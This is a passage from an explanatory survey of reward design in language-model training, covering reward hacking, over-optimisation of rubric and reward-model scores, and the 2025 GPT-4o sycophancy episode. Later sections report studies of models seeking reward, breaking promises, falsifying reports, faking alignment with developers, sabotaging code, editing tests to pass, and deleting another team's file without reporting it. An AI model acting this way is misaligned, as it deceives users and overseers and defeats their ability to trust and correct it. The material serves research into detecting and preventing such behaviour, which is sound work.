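where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ is the student. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the score is −2.30 and training makes the token less likely. If the student gave it 0.1 and the teacher gives it 0.4, the score is +1.39 and the token becomes more likely.

*Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) describes one version, which works on whole outputs, as RL with these log-probability differences as the reward. The student gets feedback on every token, as in SFT, but on text it wrote itself, as in RL. The method resembles DAgger with a model in place of the human expert.

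The student needs a suitable teacher, though, and this objective doesn't reward it for surpassing the teacher, because the loss is lowest when the two models are identical. In the standard form, both models must also divide text into the same tokens. Storing the teacher's scores is also a problem for long outputs. *SWE-OPD* (2026) trains coding agents whose histories can exceed 128,000 tokens, so it stores scores only for the tokens to which the student assigns the highest probability.

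The scores don't always reflect what matters in an answer. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) found that differences in wording or formatting receive large weights even when the student has expressed the same mathematical idea as the teacher. Cao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation*, point out that the method also barely corrects tokens about which the student is confident. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.99 and the teacher gives it 0.5, the score is −0.68, but the factor of $1-p$ reduces the push to about 0.007. If the student gives a token 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.25, the score is almost the same, but the push is about 50 times larger. Cao and colleagues therefore propose matching the two probabilities directly.

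On-policy distillation may also help with the main weakness of a long series of stages. In *ACLArena*'s experiments, a variant called MMOPD strengthened several of an agent's skills and preserved others better than SDFT did. SDFT raised a search score from 25.0 to 38.0 but cut an instruction-following score from 84.8 to 53.6. Chang and colleagues mention a more ambitious design they haven't tried, in which developers train a separate expert for each field and then have all the experts teach a single student.

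## Why is it hard to specify the right reward?

RL optimises a proxy reward, a score that stands in for what the designers want. Reward hacking means raising that score in ways that don't serve the intended goal, or that harm it. A reward can score ordinary answers accurately and still fail in training, because RL reinforces whatever scores highest, including answers the designers never considered. A model can hack a reward without knowing that the reward exists, whereas reward-seeking means acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards.

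### When a proxy can mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when raising a proxy could ever lower the true reward. They call two reward functions hackable if some pair of policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, comes out in opposite orders:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Here $J_1$ and $J_2$ are a policy's average scores under the two functions.

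Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 point to the owner. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. This proxy reward is hackable because it can reverse the owner's preferences. If the reward covers both the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks two sets of rooms in the opposite order from the owner, so leaving out the kitchen seems harmless.

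The proxy stops being harmless once the robot can act at random. Suppose the robot tosses a coin and cleans the attic on heads and nothing on tails. On average, this scores 0.5 on the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner. Cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 but is worth 1, so the proxy again reverses the owner's ranking. Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies can use any probabilities, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that give every policy the same score. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't avoid the problem. The result is relevant to language models because they sample their tokens at random.

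The theorem is less alarming than it sounds because it counts a reversal of any size, even between two policies that training would never reach. Skalse and colleagues note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that its reward would undervalue doing so. They also stress that a hackable reward will not necessarily be hacked.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to the practical concern. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives it as follows: take a proxy $\tilde r$ that correlates with the true reward $r$ under a reference policy, and call it hackable if

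$$J_r(\pi^*_{\tilde r}) < J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi^*_{\tilde r}$ is the best policy according to the proxy. In other words, optimising the proxy leaves the designers worse off than they were with the reference policy. Suppose the robot starts by cleaning each room half the time, independently, which is worth 1.5 on average. The attic-only reward has a correlation of 0.58 with the owner's, which looks respectable. But a robot that learns to clean the attic and nothing else is worth only 1. With the attic-and-bedroom reward, it would end up worth at least 2.

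### Sparse and shaped rewards

The reward that best matches the designers' goal is often sparse, meaning the model rarely receives it, for example only when it finishes a task. Sparse rewards make learning slow, so designers add smaller rewards for progress. This practice, called reward shaping, can change which policy earns the most reward.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) uses a bicycle example to show how an added reward can encourage the wrong behaviour. The cyclist loses 1 point for every move and earns 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back still loses 1, so the cyclist can gain a point every two moves by going back and forth forever. This happened in a 1998 experiment by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated cyclist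 for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles around its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that avoids the problem. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds the following bonus to a move from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

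The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much less later rewards count. Suppose $\gamma$ is 1, so that they count in full, and the potential rises by 3 with each move towards the goal. A move forward then adds a bonus of 3 and a move back subtracts 3, so going back and forth loses 2 points, as it did without the bonus.

The reason is simple when $\gamma$ is 1. Adding up the bonuses along a route gives

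$$\big(\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big) + \big(\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots + \big(\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_{T-1})\big) = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potentials in the middle cancel, so every route from the same start to the same end gets the same total bonus, and the best route stays the best. A similar cancellation works with discounting. Ng and colleagues also prove that any other change to the rewards, apart from rescaling them, can make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment.

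The same idea applies to rewards for steps of reasoning. One method described earlier estimates a solution's chance of success after each step by continuing it several times. If the estimate falls from 6/8 to 1/8 at the third step, a designer could set that step's reward to the change, −0.625. These changes add up to the final result minus the starting estimate, however many steps the solution has. If the reward for each step were the estimate itself, ten needless steps at 6/8 would earn 7.5 points, and the model would learn to pad its solutions.

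Potential-based shaping has two limits for language models. First, in the basic form of GRPO, the bonuses add the same amount to the score of every rollout for a prompt, so subtracting the group's mean removes them. They can speed up learning only if the algorithm gives credit to individual steps. Second, shaping is guaranteed only to preserve the policies that are optimal under the original reward, so it doesn't fix a reward that is wrong.

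### A reward for admitting ignorance

Even a reward for factual questions requires a decision about values. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns $-c$. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns an average of

$$p - c(1-p)$$

This is above zero only when $p > c/(1+c)$:

| Penalty for a wrong answer, $c$ | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above |
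|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

The first row is a plain correctness reward, which gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, so it encourages the guessing described earlier. The right value of $c$ depends on the use. A pub quiz might call for 0 and a question about drug doses for 9 or more.

The penalty can also interfere with learning. Suppose $c$ is 3 and a group of eight rollouts contains one correct answer, five wrong ones and two that say "I don't know". The correct answer has an advantage of +1.68 and each "I don't know" has +1.07, so training reinforces each "I don't know" almost two-thirds as strongly as the correct answer. If the model eventually says "I don't know" in all eight rollouts, the rewards are equal and it learns nothing more from the question, even if it could have learned to solve it. A designer could reduce this risk by starting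 with a small penalty and raising it as the model improves.

Verifier mistakes also shift the threshold. If the verifier rejects one right answer in ten because of its wording, the model needs an 83% chance of being right, instead of 75%, before answering raises its expected reward.

### Over-optimisation

For open-ended tasks, the reward usually comes from a model, which makes mistakes that nobody has listed. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a policy trains against such a reward for a long time. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs. They trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels, then trained a policy on a proxy's scores and checked the results with the gold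 model.

The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For RL, the gold score followed the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the proxy. The formula implies that the gold score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and is back where it started at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, which is 2.7 times as far. A policy that drifts that far has lost everything it gained, whatever its proxy score.

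Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the fall in gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training but didn't over-optimise more, and its gold score peaked at about the same KL divergence.

Random errors in the proxy can't easily explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score equals the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. An output that scores 2 points higher on the proxy then has a true score 1 point higher on average. With this kind of noise, the true score would rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it would still rise. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise must follow a different distribution or something else is going wrong. The policy may be reaching unusual outputs on which the proxy's errors are no longer random.

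*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods such as DPO, which don't use a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences in place of a gold score. The formula for RL also fitted these results, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for the length of outputs didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

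A model trained on rubric scores can also learn to raise its score without giving better answers. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the model on HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult medical prompts not used in training. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. Because the two scores moved in opposite directions, the gap can't be explained by GPT-4o-mini being more generous by a fixed amount. In science, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

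### A planted flaw

Real judges have many biases at once, so it's hard to prove that any one of them caused the damage. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added known biases by giving a response a bonus if it had a chosen feature, such as particular words, a set format or self-praise. They tracked the judge's score without the bonus separately.

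Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. On an instruction-following dataset, it began to exploit the bonus for particular words around step 116, the bonus for format around step 301 and the bonus for self-praise around step 478. Hacking started earlier when the rewarded feature tended to appear in good answers at the beginning of training, probably because RL reinforced the two together. The clearest harm came from the self-praise bonus in medicine, where the model scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus.

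In the other two runs, the model never learned to exploit the bonus. Wang and colleagues think this is because it rarely produced the rewarded feature in those settings. A flawed reward is harmless until the policy happens to try the behavior it wrongly rewards, so a short trial run can make a bad reward look safe.

### Credit that stronger judges reject

In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues separated two ways in which a rubric reward can fail: the judge may apply the criteria wrongly, or the criteria may leave out something important. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. At intervals of 25 steps, they looked at the criteria for which the model had just gained credit, and asked three leading models from different companies to check them. A credit counted as wrong only if all three rejected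 it, so the figures are probably underestimates:

| Training judge | Field | Share of new credits rejected by all three |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| Strong | Science | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two-thirds of the credit the model was newly learning to earn was undeserved. This also hurt the model's HealthBench score, which peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score kept improving to the end of the run. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge in the same way.

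The judges made three kinds of mistake about equally often. They gave full credit when a response met only part of a criterion, credited claims that the response implied but never stated, and accepted a related idea in place of the required one. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. A better judge therefore seems to make fewer mistakes of each kind without eliminating any.

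Using a strong judge didn't solve the second problem. With the rubrics, the three leading models chose the trained medical model's answers over the original's on 85.8% of prompts, but when they compared the same answers without rubrics, they chose the original's on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

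Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics put too much weight on what a response should include and too little on what it should avoid. About 90% of the weight went to criteria that a response could meet by containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% to avoiding errors or other faults. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is only a correlation, and the team trained each set-up only once. Models also judged the quality of the responses, and they may share biases.

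### Why adding up criteria can fail

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, from September 2026, tests a different explanation, the usual practice of adding up the criteria. It measures the coverage and appropriateness of medical answers. Coverage is the share of HealthBench's detailed criteria that an answer meets, which is similar to what the training rewards. Appropriateness is whether the answer makes the right decision for the patient, judged by separate criteria that physicians wrote and that were not used in training. A model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, applied both sets of criteria.

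Training Qwen3-4B on rubrics raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model's answers were four times as long, and important advice was hard to find in them. In one case that required an ambulance, the instruction to call 911 came after more than 2,000 characters. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

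When a reward is a sum, easy points can make up for a missing decision. The study measured this before any training by editing answers to 300 medical cases and scoring them again. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, no more than the change from a harmless paraphrase. A model could therefore drop the key advice, add a medical term and still get a higher reward.

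One remedy is to group criteria and give credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. In the earlier example about sodium bicarbonate, an answer with no dose still scored 0.58 when the points for each criterion were added up. If the dose and the calculation form one group, that answer scores 4/12, or 0.33, because the calculation gets no credit without the dose. An answer with both but no explanation still scores 0.67.

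The study compared this with several other changes:

| Training reward for Qwen3-4B | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of the criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Sum, with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall judgement | 36.7 | 34.9 |
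| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

ProRubric, the study's own method, rewrites each group of criteria as a single description and adds a clause that cancels the credit for a serious fault, such as delaying urgent care. Grouping the original criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and a single overall judgement recovered almost two-fifths. Shorter answers and new weights made almost no difference. This is good evidence that summing caused a substantial part of the fall, but more than half of the fall remained under every RL reward in the table. ProRubric still adds up the groups, so extra material still raises the score, and the model trained with it wrote answers about three times as long as the untrained model's.

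Removing the clauses about serious faults partly tests Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation. Doing so lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points, less than the typical variation between ProRubric's runs. Summing therefore seems to matter more here, though a few clauses can't cover everything a rubric leaves out.

The effect also depended on the field. Training on summed criteria lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. The study doesn't explain why appropriateness rose in writing. In science, grouping the original criteria hardly helped, and only the rewritten groups made a clear difference.

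Plain SFT did better than any of these rewards in medicine. A model that imitated the answers released with the rubric dataset scored 66.3 for appropriateness, well above the untrained model, and matched ProRubric's HealthBench score. Rubrics probably helped to select those answers. If so, the same kind of criteria did no visible harm when used to choose among finished answers, but did damage when a policy could keep adjusting its answers to them. Where good demonstrations exist, imitating them can therefore be safer than optimising an imperfect description of what makes them good.

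### ChatGPT becomes a flatterer

The best-known failure of a reward in a commercial product came in April 2025, when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed this to relying too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account a few days later.

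During RL, OpenAI uses a weighted mixture of rewards for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the new reward, together with other changes, weakened the main reward that had limited flattery.

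Each change had looked beneficial by itself. Suppose, for example, that an honest answer scores 1 point more than a flattering one, and two changes each add 0.6 to the flattering answer's score. The honest answer still leads by 0.4 after either change alone, but with both, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 and RL starts to reinforce it.

OpenAI's checks before launch didn't stop the update. Its automatic tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users. It finished the release on 25 April, changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day.

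The user trial was a poor check on this reward because both relied on the same kind of evidence. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, ratings will favour a flattering model in training and in testing. The rubric studies found a similar problem, in which coverage improved while results judged in other ways got worse. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before launches and will block a release over concerns about behaviour even if the user trials look good. OpenAI is candid about its decision but gives no measurements, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from the thumbs ratings.

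### How well the remedies work

A KL penalty limits how much a model changes, whether the changes are good or bad. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it worked much like stopping early. A policy that had moved a given distance had the same gold score with or without the penalty, though they caution that this may depend on their settings. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found something similar with rubrics. A penalty strong enough to restore appropriateness also returned coverage to about where it had started.

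There is better evidence for using a stronger judge. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, this greatly reduced false credit and at least halved the loss of overall quality. The main drawback is cost, since the judge has to read every rollout. The stronger judge in Yang and colleagues' study cost about 20 times as much per token as the one they trained with. Even a strong judge can't enforce a requirement that the rubric leaves out.

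Another approach is to keep changing the rubric so that the policy can't rely on any one weakness. Yang and colleagues ignore a random selection of criteria at each step, a method they call rubric dropout. All rollouts for a prompt face the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable. A trick that satisfies one vague criterion, such as "well-organized", then pays off only some of the time. These are the stronger judge's scores for Qwen3-8B:

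| Criteria dropped | Medicine, best | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but hardly changed the best score, so it mostly helps developers who train for too long. Dropping 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none. Dropping similar criteria together worked better than dropping them separately, because otherwise a near-copy of a missing criterion can keep rewarding the same trick. Putting more weight on the criteria that best separated the rollouts did worse than ordinary training, perhaps because the model was learning to game those criteria.

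Early stopping would have achieved nearly as much in these runs, but the developer has to know when to stop, and the training reward doesn't show this because it keeps rising. Checking occasionally with stronger judges costs much less than using them for every rollout. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a test that needs no other judge. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less probable those answers are under the policy without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns what the rubric requires. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of when the rubric scores from the three leading models peaked. However, those scores were based on the same rubrics, so the test could miss faults that the rubrics don't cover.

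Stopping early also works only if training first brings real improvement. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeated the medical training and checked the model along the way, finding that appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps. A developer would have had to stop almost immediately to avoid most of the damage.

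## What does a model learn from an imperfect reward?

When RL rewards a bad answer, it makes that answer more likely, but it can also change the model's behaviour much more broadly. The model may learn a trick that works on one kind of task, a general habit of cheating, or a tendency to work out what its grader rewards and do that. All three can look the same during training but lead to different behaviour when the task or the grader changes.

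### Tricks, habits and reward-seeking

Suppose a coding model earns a reward whenever its program passes the tests, and it learns to add a line that makes the testing software skip the difficult ones. If the model has learned only this trick, it does no harm on a task without tests, such as writing up an experiment. A model with a general habit of cheating would look for another shortcut in that task, such as inventing the results. A reward-seeking model would consider how someone will score the report, and might invent results if it expected no one to check them and otherwise do the work properly.

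Reward-seeking and reward hacking can each occur without the other. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives an example of each combination:

| | Reward hacking | No reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward-seeking** | A model fakes a pass on the tests because it concludes that this will score higher | A model leaves the tests alone because it expects a grader to notice |
| **No reward-seeking** | A boat in a video game spins in circles to collect points, with no concept of a grader | A model solves the task as intended without thinking about its score |

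The top right case is the hardest to detect, because the model does what its designers want.

Some models reason openly about their graders. In one test, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, while a stray block of data described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model returned 4. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30–32% of such tests but acted to satisfy it in 39–42%. Counting mentions of the grader would therefore probably miss some cases of reward-seeking.

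### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, instead measure how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. One of their tests uses two ways to build a list in Python, a compact "comprehension" and an ordinary loop. Neither is more correct. The test works as follows:

1. Generate thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, which state that graders reward comprehensions and that users prefer loops.
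2. Fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents.
3. Fine-tune a second copy on documents that swap the two preferences.
4. Give both copies the same coding tasks and compare how often they write comprehensions.

If $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is the rate of a feature $f$ when the grader $G$ wants it and the other party $D$ wants its opposite, the measure is

$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

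For example, if the first copy writes comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows users would have a negative gap, and one that always writes comprehensions would have a gap of zero, however strongly it prefers them.

The team could have stated the grader's preference in the prompt, but models tend to respond as if such claims were unreliable or part of a test. The documents also never describe how AI models behave, so a model can't copy the behaviour from them.

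The second party is necessary because a model may infer one party's wishes from another's. In an early experiment without a second party, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favored comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership would support the law and started writing comprehensions. Similarly, a model whose only goal is to help users might adopt the grader's style because it assumes users share it.

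### The trend during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a run that trained o3's capabilities with RL, without safety training. They compared the grader with users, with OpenAI's leadership and with a fictional EU law, using three features of coding style. This required 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint.

The gap in the grader's favour over each of the three other parties grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks. The gaps between those other parties changed comparatively little, so the model wasn't just becoming more responsive to authority in general. The increase was clear on short Python problems and on a task about keeping a promise, but mixed on two of the other main sets.

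The promise task also allowed a test of honesty. A supervisor asks the model to promise not to use a certain file-editing tool, but the model can't finish its work without that tool. This time, the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. The model broke its promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
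|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing didn't make it less honest. Its behavior changed greatly when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents said that the leadership wanted the task finished. A second task, which pressured the model to falsify reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern.

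### Does the measure work?

In one check, the researchers tested the measure on models with a known goal. They fine-tuned three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python problems, the measure correctly identified whom each copy was trained to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader.

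A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research, a safety research group, had trained to reward hack by editing test files to pass coding tasks. For gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points in the original model to 86 in the reward hacker. For Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, it rose from 2 to 15. Both results concern comprehensions in short Python problems. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the models had apparently learned something broader than how to do that.

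The evidence for a trend during RL comes from a single run of one model family, and mostly from short tasks. The checkpoints also lacked safety training, so the results don't show how the o3 that OpenAI released would have behaved.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji applied the same method to versions of Olmo 3 from before and after RL with verifiable rewards, and did not reproduce the finding. This may mean that RL doesn't always increase reward-seeking, or that Olmo's training was too different from o3's. The test itself might also have failed. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get the documents and training right, and they warn that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret.

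### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

A model doesn't need a concept of reward to earn a high one. It could learn a separate good habit for every training environment. *Physics of RL*, a post that presents a simple mathematical model, examines when reward-seeking would win out over such habits. In each environment, the average reward is

$$p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

where $p$ is the share of rollouts in which the model reasons about its reward, $a$ is the average reward of those rollouts, and $b$ is the average reward of the rest. Training can make reward-seeking more common by raising $p$, or it can improve the ordinary skill $b$ until reward-seeking has no advantage.

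Suppose $p$ is 1%, $a$ is 0.6 and $b$ is 0.3. If training adjusts the log-odds of each quantity by gradient ascent on the average reward, the gradient for $p$ is $p(1-p)(a-b)$, or about 0.003. The gradient for $b$ is $(1-p)\,b(1-b)$, or about 0.21, which is about 70 times as large. In a single environment, the ordinary skill therefore catches up while reward-seeking is still at about 1%.

Now suppose there are 100 environments. Reasoning about reward carries over fully from each one to all the others, while each ordinary skill is useful only where the model learned it. The total push towards reward-seeking is about 0.30, while the push on each ordinary skill is still 0.21, so reward-seeking becomes common before the ordinary skills do. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it takes for this to happen.

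This result depends on ordinary skills not transferring. If they also transferred fully, their push would be 100 times as large too, and reward-seeking would lose again. One reader of the post pointed out that arithmetic probably transfers widely, though it has nothing to do with seeking reward. The post calls many of its assumptions unrealistic and proposes experiments to test them.

A more general theory followed in December 2026 with Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by Teun van der Weij and co-authors, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The paper introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. It also predicts that, for the same total computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. The o3 results are compatible with this prediction but don't test it, because they follow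 one run and don't compare different amounts of variety.

Variety in training data usually improves generalisation, as random command words did for SFT models in Sokoban. But if the theory is right, developers can't rely on variety alone to prevent reward-seeking, and adding variety may even encourage it.

### From cheating to sabotage

Reward hacking can also affect behaviour unrelated to the reward. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave a model information about possible hacks, then trained it with RL in real coding environments where those hacks worked. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to reason about malicious goals, cooperate with malicious actors and pretend to share its developers' aims. When it worked as a coding agent, it tried to sabotage code, including the study's own code.

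The experiment shows that sabotage can appear even when the reward doesn't favour it. It doesn't measure how often a model would find the hacks by itself, because the researchers had told the model about them.

After ordinary safety training, which used RL from human feedback on chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved on agentic tasks. Three measures worked better: preventing reward hacking, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable (inoculation prompting).

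Giving a model permission to cheat during training may make it safer. The Decoder, a news site, reports that prompts with strict warnings against hacking led to much more misbehaviour, while prompts that encouraged it led to much less. The proposed explanation is that the instructions change what the model learns from a successful cheat. If the prompt forbids cheating, RL rewards the model for breaking a rule, and it may learn to break rules elsewhere. If the prompt allows cheating, RL rewards the same action as following instructions.

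However, inoculation doesn't fix the reward, and the model still learns to cheat. Højmark and colleagues cite later work in which it could still lead to undesirable generalisation.

A model that learns one reward hack doesn't always go on to use others. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test with about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit, in which the researchers found it harder than expected to produce reward hacking with RL. They suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry hacking over from one problem to another. In experiments with SFT, GPT-OSS models carried it over much more readily. How far bad behaviour spreads therefore seems to depend on the starting model as well as the reward.

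### Rewarding good behaviour can spread too

The same kind of generalisation could be useful if the reward favours good behaviour. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They wrote realistic conversations that put pressure on qualities such as truthfulness, openness to correction and concern for human welfare, then mixed a small amount of this data into ordinary RL.

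The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks than a model with the same starting point and the same amount of RL computation. The benchmarks covered deception, reward hacking, harmful advice and other problems, and none had been used in training. Even when the special data covered only health conversations, the model improved on tests of deception and reward hacking in other fields.

The model was also harder to corrupt. Prompts that told it to adopt a harmful persona did less damage to it than to the comparison model, while prompts that asked for helpful behaviour worked about equally well on both. It also resisted fine-tuning on bad medical advice better than another model, but that model had received no RL, and the researchers acknowledge that ordinary RL could explain some of the difference.

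In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the main experiments with open models and public code. They reproduced the core results on GPT-OSS-20B but got much weaker results on two other models. They suggest that their synthetic data weren't good enough to improve those models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

Together, these studies give reasonable evidence that a well-designed reward can have broad benefits, but they don't establish what the model has learned. A model that is better at recognising what graders of honesty want would also score higher on many honesty tests. The tests in OpenAI's study used different tasks and grading methods, which makes this less likely to be the full explanation.

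### How often do the newest models cheat?

In early December 2026, news stories reported very low cheating rates for the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models, using figures from the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the AI safety company Gray Swan had just launched. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the tracker's reward-hacking test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI與Anthropic新模型評測出爐 複雜任務作弊率大降至5%以下* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news story, gives a rate of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5.

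The differences between companies are large, but they don't by themselves measure a decline over time. Gray Swan also uses a broad definition of reward hacking, which includes crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space on a shared system. It deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

Other tests give quite different numbers. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a check or altering the function that evaluates the work. Cheating rates ranged from 0% to 13.9%. Højmark and colleagues report that in June 2026 the testing organisation METR found a higher cheating rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. Such results depend on which shortcuts a test offers and which its designers can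 detect.

Even a low rate of cheating can matter for an agent that performs many tasks. If the 0.8% rate held in deployment, an agent would cheat about eight times in every 1,000 tasks.

### Why less visible cheating doesn't settle the matter

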